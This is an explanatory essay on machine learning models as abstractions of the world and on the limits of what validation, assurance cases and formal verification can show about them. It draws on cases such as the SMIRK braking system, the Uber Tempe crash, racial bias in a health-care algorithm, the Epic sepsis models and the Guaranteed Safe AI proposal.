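# Machine learning models as abstractions, and what validation can establish about them

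## What a model is, what it leaves out, and what assurance asks

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples, such as photographs in which someone has marked every pedestrian. Companies build these functions into cars, medical devices and other products, and need reasons to believe that each product will behave acceptably once people depend on it. Those reasons come mostly from tests on recorded data or in simulators, sometimes from mathematical proofs, and from written arguments that tie the results together. All of these rely on a simplified version of the world, so what they can establish depends on what that version leaves out. Researchers disagree about how far the conclusions apply to the real world.

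### Models and their targets

Scientists use the word "model" for something they study in place of something else. *Models in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses "target system", or "target", for the part of the world that a model stands for. For example, the target of a small wooden car in a wind tunnel is a real car. The wooden car has the real car's shape but not its material, which is enough to study airflow.

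A road map is also a model, and its target is a road network. The cartographer leaves out trees, parked cars, the colours of houses and nearly everything else on the ground. These omissions make the map useful, because a map that kept everything would be as big as the country and no easier to navigate. Leaving features of the target out of a model is called abstraction. Cartographers also idealise, which means they put in things they know to be false. On a 1:250,000 map, a line one millimetre wide corresponds to a strip of ground 250 metres across, which is wider than any ordinary road. The standard example of idealisation in physics is a model of motion on an ice rink that assumes no friction, although real ice has a little.

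Many models involve both abstraction and idealisation. A classical model of the planets abstracts by leaving out every property except their positions over time, and idealises by treating them as perfect spheres. Philosophers disagree about where abstraction ends and idealisation begins. Some hold that an abstraction is never false, because it only leaves things out. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, count it as abstraction even when the modeller neglects something that affects the outcome. For example, an equation for a falling body with no term for air resistance omits the air and also gives the wrong speed. The same ambiguity arises in engineering. A specification that mentions only upright pedestrians merely omits the others, but anyone who bases a test plan on it is treating all pedestrians as upright.

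Whether an omission does harm depends on the question. King (2025), in *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories*, a draft on models in physics, treats abstraction as relative to what one wants to explain. The colour of a pendulum never matters to its period, while the mass of its string matters only for some purposes. Similarly, most road maps leave out the heights of bridges, which is harmless for car drivers but can be dangerous for the driver of a tall lorry. So we can't usefully say whether a map is accurate until someone states what it is for. The philosopher Ronald Giere makes a similar point, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation*, that a claim of similarity between a model and its target needs to specify the respects and the degree.

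### How examples become a function

Supervised learning is the most common way to produce a machine learning model. This section's running example is SMIRK, an emergency braking system described in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022). A group of Swedish research institutes and companies built SMIRK and published it with the full argument for its safety. It runs only in a driving simulator, and its makers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle. Its pedestrian detector is a function that takes a camera image and returns boxes around any people in it.

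To make such a function, developers collect n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an image and each y is the correct set of boxes for it. They choose a flexible family of functions f_θ, in which θ stands for a large set of adjustable numbers, and a loss ℓ, which measures how far the function's output is from the correct answer. Training is a search for values of θ that make the average loss small:

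(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The trained model is the function that the search finds. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, so whatever the model encodes about pedestrians comes from the examples, the family of functions and the loss.

A small average loss on the training examples is little evidence by itself that a function will work on new ones. A function that stored every training image with its answer would score perfectly on those images but be useless on a new one. Developers therefore keep some data back and measure the finished function on it, which is called a held-out test. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, treat this test as central to checking a trained model. The score estimates how well the function will do on new examples of the same kind, with a margin of error that shrinks as the test set grows.

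The SMIRK team tested their detector more strictly than a random split would. They trained it on three of the simulator's eight human figures, used two for tests during development, and saved the last three, including the only child, for an independent final test. Within 80 metres the system found the child in 99.4% of the images, which is evidence that it can generalise from simulated adults to a simulated boy.

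### Three models in one car

SMIRK's radar first picks up an object ahead. If a collision is less than four seconds away, the software passes the latest camera image to the detector. When the detector finds a pedestrian, a second trained network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data, and hand-written rules reject implausible detections, such as flying people. The car brakes, at full power, only if the detection passes both checks. The safety argument involves three models, each with its own omissions.

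The trained detector is a model of how pedestrians look to a camera. It works on a single image, so it leaves out movement. Its output cannot depend on where a person stood a second ago or which way she is heading. This omission is tolerable here because the radar supplies speeds to another part of the system.

The developers' description is a model of the environment and of the behaviour they want in it. It defines the environment by the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system should work. For SMIRK these are a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. This pedestrian is an idealisation, because real people change speed and direction as they walk. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The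 description leaves out people sitting or lying on the road, because the requirements cover only upright poses.

Testers use a simulator in place of the real world. Its pedestrians move in straight lines, its one child is a boy, and its road workers are all men. Borg and colleagues note that nothing appears in a scene unless it is scripted, and that the scenes barely vary apart from clouds moving overhead. The lack of unscripted objects matters most for false alarms. A car on a real road meets deer, plastic bags and oddly shaped shadows, but the objects SMIRK had to avoid braking for were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders.

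In SMIRK, the description and the stand-in are also not independent of each other. The team took its list of pedestrians in the operational design domain from the simulator's catalogue of figures, which also supplied the images. The data were therefore almost certain to meet the team's requirement that they include every type of pedestrian in that domain, and they did. Comparing the list with the images could not have revealed that girls were missing from both.

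Comparing a dataset with a set of requirements is informative when the two have separate origins. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) wrote requirements for a detector on British roads in daylight and variable weather, then checked a public collection of driving videos against each requirement. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe and contained no fog, nobody running, no umbrellas, and no examples of the signal-controlled "pelican" crossings common in Britain. In most of the images, the pedestrians were much closer than the 50 metres at which the car would have to decide whether to stop. The team concluded that the collection was not good enough for the purpose, and could explain exactly why by referring to their written requirements.

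To keep their scenario manageable, Gauerhof and colleagues assumed that pedestrians cross the road only at the crossing. Checking data against the description cannot show that this assumption is wrong, because the assumption is part of the description.

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle under automated control struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time the label changed. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design made no provision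 for pedestrians outside crosswalks. This omission does not explain the crash on its own. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures among the contributing factors, and such procedures are meant to find omissions like this one.

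Physical tests also rely on stand-ins. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three production cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road in the dark, varying its clothes and the street lighting. On an unlit road with low beams, a Mazda CX-5 cut its speed by 30% when the mannequin wore black. Neither the Mazda nor a Honda CR-V slowed at all when it wore reflective strips, which people wear to be safer. A Subaru Forester braked to a stop in every trial but one. Three cars are too few to show how common the fault is, but testing the Mazda only with a plainly dressed mannequin would have given no reason to suspect it.

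### Verification, validation and assurance

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, the precise statement of how it should behave. Validation means gathering evidence that the system does what people need in practice.

In one of SMIRK's simulator runs, the car met its specification but did not protect the pedestrian. The specification required the car to begin emergency braking when a collision with a pedestrian was imminent, and in all 25 scripted pedestrian scenarios it did so at the first possible video frame. In one scenario, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second. The run was still a success as verification, because the braking began when it should have.

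The numerical requirements leave the same kind of gap. One of them allowed false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres. On the final test data, the detector alone produced 0.21% and failed. Adding the anomaly detector reduced the figure to 0.015%, but raised the miss rate for pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. That was still under the permitted 7%, so the system passed. Verification only tests the system against the specification, so it can't establish whether 7% is a sensible limit or whether fewer false detections justified missing more pedestrians.

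ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard that was still in draft when the SMIRK team followed it, usefully distinguishes verification, which covers hazardous situations the developers already know about, from validation, which is a search for those they don't. A simulator that contains only what someone has scripted is poorly suited to that search.

The word "validation" has two meanings that are often confused. In machine learning, it usually refers to the measurements developers make repeatedly during training to tune the process. Ashmore and colleagues point out that this differs essentially from validation in software engineering, which is an independent assessment of whether a system satisfies its users' needs. A "validation score" in a machine learning paper is therefore not evidence of validation in the engineering sense, which is the sense used from here on.

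Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in use, and also the work of providing that confidence. That work usually produces an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. When the argument concerns safety, engineers call it a safety case. It starts from a broad claim, such as that the pedestrian detector is safe enough within its operational design domain, and breaks it into narrower claims about the requirements, data, training, tests and installation in the vehicle, until each rests on a document or result that a reviewer can inspect. SMIRK's case follows a framework from the University of York and has 34 such items. It covers a car alone on a country road in good weather with at most one person in front of it.

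The claims about tests are claims about the simulator. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not systematically analysed how the case would carry over to a real vehicle. They did not have to, since nobody will drive SMIRK, but a company selling a car would. Naval engineers face a similar problem when they tow a 1:100 model of a ship through water to learn what resistance the ship will meet. They cannot simply multiply the model's resistance by a hundred, because the relation is complicated and nonlinear, but they have studied it closely enough to use the model as evidence about the ship. No comparable formula connects a detector's score on test images with the number of people it will miss on real streets.

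## What is lost between a phenomenon and a trained model

Most of what a trained model leaves out is lost before training starts. The average loss is computed over pairs of inputs x and answers y, and it has no term for what people do once they see the model's output. Before anyone can compute it, somebody has to choose what y measures, which values y can take, what goes into x, and where and when to collect the pairs. Each choice leaves something out, and a held-out test usually can't reveal what, because the same choices produced the test data.

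### The quantity to predict

Developers often cannot measure the thing they care about, so they train the model on a measurable proxy instead. American health systems rely on proxies when they choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm that ranks patients for these programmes. The study used the algorithm's risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, and the patients' medical records and insurance claims.

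The algorithm's score uses cost as a proxy for need, and need as a proxy for benefit. The programme should admit the patients who would benefit most, but benefit is hard to estimate, so health systems assume that those with the greatest needs will benefit most. Insurance claims don't record need, so the algorithm's maker trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs for the year. This was reasonable because sicker people usually cost more and one aim of the programme was to save money.

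As a forecast of cost, the score worked about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Statisticians call this property calibration across groups:

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White]

Here C is the cost, R is the risk score and E is the average. The equality failed when Obermeyer and colleagues replaced cost with health. At the 97th percentile of risk, where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of illnesses, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. An accurate forecast of cost therefore had to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White one, even though race was not an input. In a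 simulation, the team replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The team then trained three new models using the same patients, inputs and method, changing only y. The table shows what the highest-scoring 3% of patients accounted for under each model.

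| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of the three could be defended on predictive performance alone, yet the share of Black patients selected nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The doctors who made the final enrolment decisions corrected little of this. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

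A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only conditions a doctor has diagnosed. Patients with poor access to care probably have more undiagnosed illness, so the count may understate the gap. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed a gap in the same direction as the diagnoses.

### The categories

After choosing a quantity, developers have to divide it into categories, and the model cannot represent things that fall between them. The software in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe labelled objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other", and used the label to predict where each object was going. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane and that an "other" object would stay where it was. It assigned no destination to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, it could still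 have used the woman's measured speed to predict that she would cross, but only if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian, which it never did.

The investigators' timeline shows how the car ran out of time:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
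| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car reported no sensor failure, and its sensors tracked the pedestrian until the impact. Each time the software changed its label for her, it lost her earlier positions, which would have shown her walking steadily across the road. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to guard against false alarms. By then it could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of one. The car hit her at 39 mph only because several design decisions combined, including the missing category.

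Even categories that experts have defined carefully can cause trouble. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and American hospitals use at least three official definitions: one common in research, one for reporting on hospital quality and one for public health statistics. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied all three to the same 198,494 hospital visits. It counted 5,832 cases under the research definition, 2,366 under the quality definition and 3,881 under the public health definition.

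They then compared a single model's scores with each set of cases, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.89 on the research definition, which the team had used to train the model, 0.94 on the quality definition and 0.85 on the public health one. The patients and the model were the same in each comparison, so a hospital has to choose a definition of sepsis before it can determine how well the model detects it.

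### The variables recorded

A model's inputs can include only what somebody recorded, and people keep records for their own purposes, such as billing. Low spending in a claims database can mean that a patient is healthy or that she can't get to a doctor. If the database has no column for access to care, a model trained on it can't distinguish the two cases. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) uses this example to argue that modellers should state their assumptions about unobserved variables.

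Sometimes the variable exists but arrives too late. The software company Epic sells a sepsis model that recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. The model's second version gives unreliable scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Epic recommends ignoring those scores. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed that advice in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model at four American health systems. This excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of the sepsis cases, depending on how quickly each system ran its blood tests. The published accuracy figures therefore do not cover those patients, some of whom were presumably among the most urgent.

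Records also contain the opinions of the people who made them. Epic's first version counted antibiotic orders among its inputs, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. A model can score well by relying on such orders, but its predictions are then useless as a warning. Dutta and colleagues checked the second version for this problem by keeping only the predictions it made before clinicians acted. For the research definition, the AUC did not fall when they excluded predictions made after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used the first order for a lactic acid test as the cutoff, although a measure of precision improved. So the model gives some early warning, but how much depends on which order one takes as the first sign of a doctor's suspicion.

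### The cases sampled

Developers train medical models on patients from some hospitals and sell them to others. Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's first sepsis model when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. They measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, and it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

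In the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the drop by pointing to the choice of y rather than the change of hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and removed the scores of patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides had defined sepsis differently. The gap between 0.63 and 0.83 therefore combines the effects of changing the hospital and changing y.

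To isolate the effect of the setting, Wong and colleagues held the definition fixed and compared results across their four health systems, using 227,091 hospital visits. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second version's ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 after each system had tuned it on its own past patients. Even after this tuning, the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's alert threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alarms.

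The second version did worst at the two specialist referral centres, where patients are sicker and more of them develop sepsis late in their stay. Four sites are too few to establish a pattern, but a 2023 study of the first version at nine other hospitals also suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill (described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Conditions missing from the training data pose a harder problem than a different mix of familiar ones.

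### A single date

Every dataset ends on some date, and a model trained on it does not reflect later changes in the world. Researchers often test on old data too. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 papers on computer vision and language from conferences between 2017 and 2021. Two of them used a set of English texts from 2003. Of the 195 papers that evaluated a model, 175 tested on data from the same distribution as the training data, which gives little evidence of how the model would perform on next year's data.

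Changes that happen after the training data is collected matter more for some models than for others. Dutta and colleagues trained their sepsis model on patients from the first five months of 2023, then measured its accuracy every week from March to August 2024 and detected no decline. Streets can change much faster than human bodies. After the Tempe crash, the city dug up a decorative brick path on the central reservation that had looked like a place to cross, and put rocks there instead. The car's crash had led to a change that made earlier maps of the site out of date.

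### A world that reacts to the model

Standard training assumes that examples come from a fixed distribution D, which no prediction can alter. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the subject, traces the worry about this assumption back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He thought that any authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and three colleagues put the problem into the language of machine learning. They replaced D with D(θ), the distribution that arises once people are using the model with parameters θ. The quantity to minimise is then the performative risk, the expected loss on the data that the model itself helps to bring about:

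PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

Here z is a pair (x, y). The parameters θ now appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data on which developers will judge those predictions.

Suppose, for example, that 30% of the patients on a ward deteriorate, and that a model outputs a single number θ, the predicted share. Nurses check on patients more often when the prediction is high, so the true rate becomes p = 0.30 − 0.5θ. Developers fit the model to old records, and it predicts 30%, which a test on held-out old records confirms. Once the model is in use, the rate on the ward falls to 0.30 − 0.15 = 15%, half the prediction. The developers retrain on the new records and get a prediction of 15%. The nurses then check less often, and the rate rises to 22.5%. Further retraining gives predictions of 22.5%, then 18.75%, and eventually settles at 20%, where prediction and outcome agree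 because 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

At 20% the model is perfectly accurate, but the patients are worse off than under the first model. If the loss is the squared error, the performative risk is p(1 − p) + (p − θ)², where p is the actual rate of deterioration and θ is the predicted rate. The risk is 0.16 for the accurate prediction of 20% and 0.15 for the inaccurate prediction of 30%. The inaccurate prediction has a lower risk because it makes deterioration rarer, and rarer events are easier to predict on average. The lowest risk, just under 0.149, is at a prediction of 27.5%. So when predictions affect the data, the most accurate prediction, the one with the lowest risk and the one with the best outcomes can all be different.

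Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a much more general version of this. One can always find accurate predictions efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but these predictions are often undesirable. This answers Morgenstern's pessimism about forecasting, but people who use forecasts still have to worry that an accurate one may be undesirable.

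A warning system is meant to prevent what it predicts, so perhaps its output should mean the risk if nobody acts on the warning. If so, the prediction of 30% in the example was right, and retraining made it wrong. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls the distortion that an earlier model leaves in later training data "performative bias". But nobody can check the 30% against the ward's new records, because in those records the nurses did act.

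A prediction that nobody sees changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too broad in holding that predictions affect outcomes whenever they concern people. Dutta and colleagues relied on unseen predictions having no effect when they stored their sepsis model's scores where clinicians could not see them. Wong and colleagues tested the same product with its alerts switched on. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help make its own prediction count as correct. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. The effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first version.

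### The five abstraction traps

The omissions so far concern the data. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, a 2019 paper by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three colleagues, describes five broader mistakes, which it calls "traps", in attempts to make machine learning fair. It argues that computer scientists abstract away the social setting that gives fairness its meaning.

The framing trap is to model too little of the system one wants to be fair. For example, a study of only the care management algorithm's scores would have missed the doctors who decided whom to enrol. The formalism trap is to treat a formula as the whole meaning of a social concept. The cost forecasts met one mathematical definition of fairness, calibration, while sicker Black patients lost places to healthier White ones. The portability trap is to reuse in one social setting a tool designed for another.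 Hutchinson and colleagues give the same warning about evaluating models, and add that scores like the AUC, which are calculated without choosing an alert threshold, may be a poor guide to how a model performs in any single setting.

The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. Performative prediction captures part of this, but D(θ) describes only changes that show up in the data. If nurses come to trust the alert more than their own judgement, the distribution of sepsis cases may not show it. The solutionism trap is to assume that the best solution involves technology. A hospital that misses early sepsis might gain more from running its blood tests sooner than from buying a better model.

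These are prompts for a reviewer and give no way to measure how much harm an omission does. They do show that the decision to build a model is also open to question, a point that a purely statistical account misses.

### What more data can repair

More examples of the same kind only reduce random error. Examples from the right place or a more recent date can repair losses from sampling and ageing. The second Epic model seems to support this, since it outperformed the first at all four sites after local tuning. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because Epic had also changed the type of model and corrected earlier flaws in its method, and no site ran the new version without tuning.

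If a variable is missing from the data, modellers have to collect new measurements of it. A billion more insurance claims would not distinguish healthy patients from those who can't reach a doctor, but a survey of a few thousand patients about their access to care might. Kusner and Loftus point out that even with the right variables, many different causal explanations can fit the same dataset, so modellers also need experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them.

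More data cannot repair a bad proxy. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the maker of the care management algorithm, the company repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and found the same bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training process but changed the prediction target from cost to an index combining cost and health, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

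Flaws in a model's categories also have to be fixed in its design. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times when one of them killed a pedestrian there. More laps might have shown engineers that people cross between crosswalks, but the software could not have used that information without a design change. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the revised system would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

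Feedback is the hardest loss to repair, because the data that developers need don't exist until someone deploys the model. If the hospital treated a million patients on the invented ward under a prediction of 30%, it could measure the resulting rate of 15% very precisely, but it would learn nothing about the rate under a prediction of 20%. To find that out, it would have to try other predictions on real patients or assume a rule for how nurses respond. Kim and Perdomo (2022) observed in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* that every method then available for minimising performative risk depended on strong assumptions of this kind.

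## Proofs of safety and the model of the world they assume

A test covers only the cases that somebody tried, whereas a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many, including ones for which no data exist. Proof therefore seems to offer a way round the shortage of data that limits testing. In formal verification, engineers describe the system and its specification in the same precise logical language, then prove that the system meets the specification. The result holds only for the system and its surroundings as the engineers described them. People have argued since the 1980s about how much this restriction matters, and the question matters more in practice now that AI systems can write proofs with little human effort.

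### Smith's argument

On 5 October 1960 the American missile warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station had detected its own radar signals reflecting off the rising Moon, a possibility the designers had not foreseen. The officials who assessed the threat doubted the report because the system was new, tensions were fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, and nobody launched a counterattack.

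The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith used this story at a symposium on accidental nuclear war. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argued that a proof that the warning software was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

Smith's argument starts from the fact that programs act on real things but model only some of their features. A programmer first decides which features of the world a program will deal with. A program that controls drug doses might represent a patient's weight and age but not her taste in music. Smith thinks such omissions are unavoidable and, like those on a road map, useful. But the drug goes into a real patient, who has all the properties the programmer left out. Some traffic lights have the same problem on a smaller scale. They sense waiting vehicles with metal detectors under the road, and bicycles contain too little iron to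 trigger the detectors.

Smith then argues that a proof of correctness establishes that two formal descriptions agree with each other. The specification describes what the program should achieve, and the program describes how to achieve it, step by step. People write both in terms of the same model, and the proof shows that any system following the program will satisfy the specification. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this agreement "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". The relation between the model and the world plays no part in the proof, and Smith said that nobody had a theory of it. The warning system failed because of that relation. Its designers had left the Moon out of their model, so a specification written in terms of that model would also have omitted it, and the proof could still have succeeded.

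Another of Smith's examples shows that a specification can go wrong even when no physical world is involved. A programmer wants to split a number C into two factors, A and B, and writes this specification:

A × B = C

A programmer specifies that her program must take a number C and return two numbers, A and B, such that A × B = C. She proves that the program meets this specification for every C, then runs it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof contains no mistake, because 1 × 14 = 14. She adds the conditions A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 satisfies those too. She could require both factors to be whole numbers greater than 1, but then no program can meet the specification when C is prime.

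Smith saw some value in such proofs, because attempting one forces programmers to make their model explicit, and they often find mistakes in doing so. But he doubted that anyone can write down everything they want. A company that orders a refrigerator by its temperature range, volume and price will not think to add that it mustn't throw objects across the room when the door opens. People reading a contract fill in such conditions from common sense, which the computer programs of 1985 did not have.

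He made the same objection to simulation. A simulator is built from a model, so running a program in it tests the program against that model but doesn't test the model. The objection is largely right about SMIRK's scripted simulator but a little too strong in general, because a simulator can reveal omissions in a specification that has a separate origin, and vice versa.

### Whether every system depends on such a model

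Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who studies aviation accidents, replied in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996). He agrees that proving a program correct doesn't guarantee that it will do what people intend, and says that almost everyone in software engineering already accepted this. But he denies that the problem affects every program.

Ladkin thinks Smith uses the word "model" for two different things. One is a facsimile, a separate object that resembles the original in some respects, such as a scale aeroplane in a wind tunnel. The other is a true description, such as the number five applied to a bowl of five oranges, which is true even though it leaves out their colour. Smith had written that abstraction does some "violence" to its subject, and Ladkin replies that abstraction can give exact knowledge.

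He also borrows an argument from the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, who attacked the view that people perceive only their own ideas of objects. If that were so, Berkeley said, nobody could check whether the ideas resembled the objects. Ladkin argues that engineers who could observe the world only through facsimiles would likewise be unable to tell whether a facsimile was any good. For facsimiles to work, engineers must have some direct access to the world. In that case, they can sometimes describe it directly in the specification and do without the facsimile.

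These arguments succeed for some programs. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers is about mathematics, and its specification can state exactly what people want. Ladkin also shows how to isolate some of the remaining uncertainties. Engineers can allow for broken hardware by proving that either the output is right or the hardware has failed, and for pilots' behavior by proving that the aircraft behaves properly if the pilot follows the manual. But he finds no similar method for the requirements, which he calls the logical weak point. He accepts that it may be impossible to establish precisely that a drug dispenser or a missile warning system does what its users want. He and Smith therefore hardly disagree about the false alarm of 1960.

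Ladkin's jacket example is also a poor model for safety claims. "My jacket is red" concerns one property of one object. An argument that the warning system is safe depends on a claim such as "nothing except a missile returns an echo like this". That claim covers everything the designers left out, and a single overlooked object that returns such an echo makes it false. Safety claims often take this form, because they are claims that something will never happen. Berkeley's argument does support direct access to parts of the world, but such access is not enough to establish claims of this kind.

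In *The Monist*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1999) discussed Smith's paper and identified further layers of models. He argues that a specification models a problem, a program models a possible solution, and both depend on some earlier way of dividing up the world. Programming languages are models too. High-level languages, which most programmers use, model an abstract computer, and low-level languages model the physical machine. Fetzer concludes that programmers cannot do without models embedded in other models.

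A proof about a program may fail to apply in practice because of what it assumes about the computer, as well as what it assumes about the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, gives an example from machine learning in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone proving a property of a neural network may simplify the task by treating the computer's numbers as real numbers. But computers round their results, so in the most common format 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. A proof that ignores rounding describes an idealised machine, and Hatfield-Dodds considers its conclusions irrelevant to the real one.

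### Guaranteed safe AI

Any proof that an AI system is safe needs a model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes building a model good enough to support such proofs. It describes a family of methods with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks a proof that the system's outputs meet the specification, given the world model. For example, a powerful AI system might propose settings for an electricity grid, which would take effect only if they passed the verifier.

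Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, defends the programme in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Developers currently test AI systems by looking for bad behaviour and patching it, but she points out that they cannot try every input in every setting. Makers of aircraft and nuclear power stations must meet a stricter standard, and she wants the same for advanced AI. She grants that no model matches the world perfectly, but argues that a safety proof can work with a vague model, provided that everything in the model is true.

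Sets make this precise. Let W be all the ways events could really unfold while the system is running, M the ways that the world model allows, and S the ways that the specification counts as safe. The verifier establishes that everything the model allows is safe:

M ⊆ S

To conclude that the real system is safe, W ⊆ S, one also needs the model to allow everything that can really happen:

W ⊆ M

Ammann calls a model that meets this last condition a sound overapproximation. Such a model may also allow many things that never happen, so there can be much that its builders don't know.

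Suppose engineers want to prove that a car travelling at 16 metres per second will stop within 30 metres once it brakes. A car with speed v and constant deceleration a stops in v²/2a metres. A world model that sets a at exactly 8 m/s², a reasonable figure for a dry road, predicts 16 metres and is wrong when the road is wet. A model that allows any value of a between 5 and 8 m/s² predicts at most 25.6 metres. This is less than 30, so the proof succeeds without the engineers having to know how wet the road is.

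On ice, a might be 1 and the car would need 128 metres. The engineers can extend the range down to 1, but the proof then holds only if they also limit the car to about 7.7 metres per second, or 28 km/h. If they extend the range down to zero, they cannot prove any speed safe. Widening a model makes it more likely to be true, but harder to use for proving anything useful.

In this example the model gives a range for a but no probabilities within it. Ammann wants world models to combine this kind of uncertainty with ordinary probabilities. The specification can also be probabilistic. In reply to a critic who thought the programme promised a failure rate of zero, Martinez Suñe points out that the 2024 paper allows specifications that limit the probability of harm.

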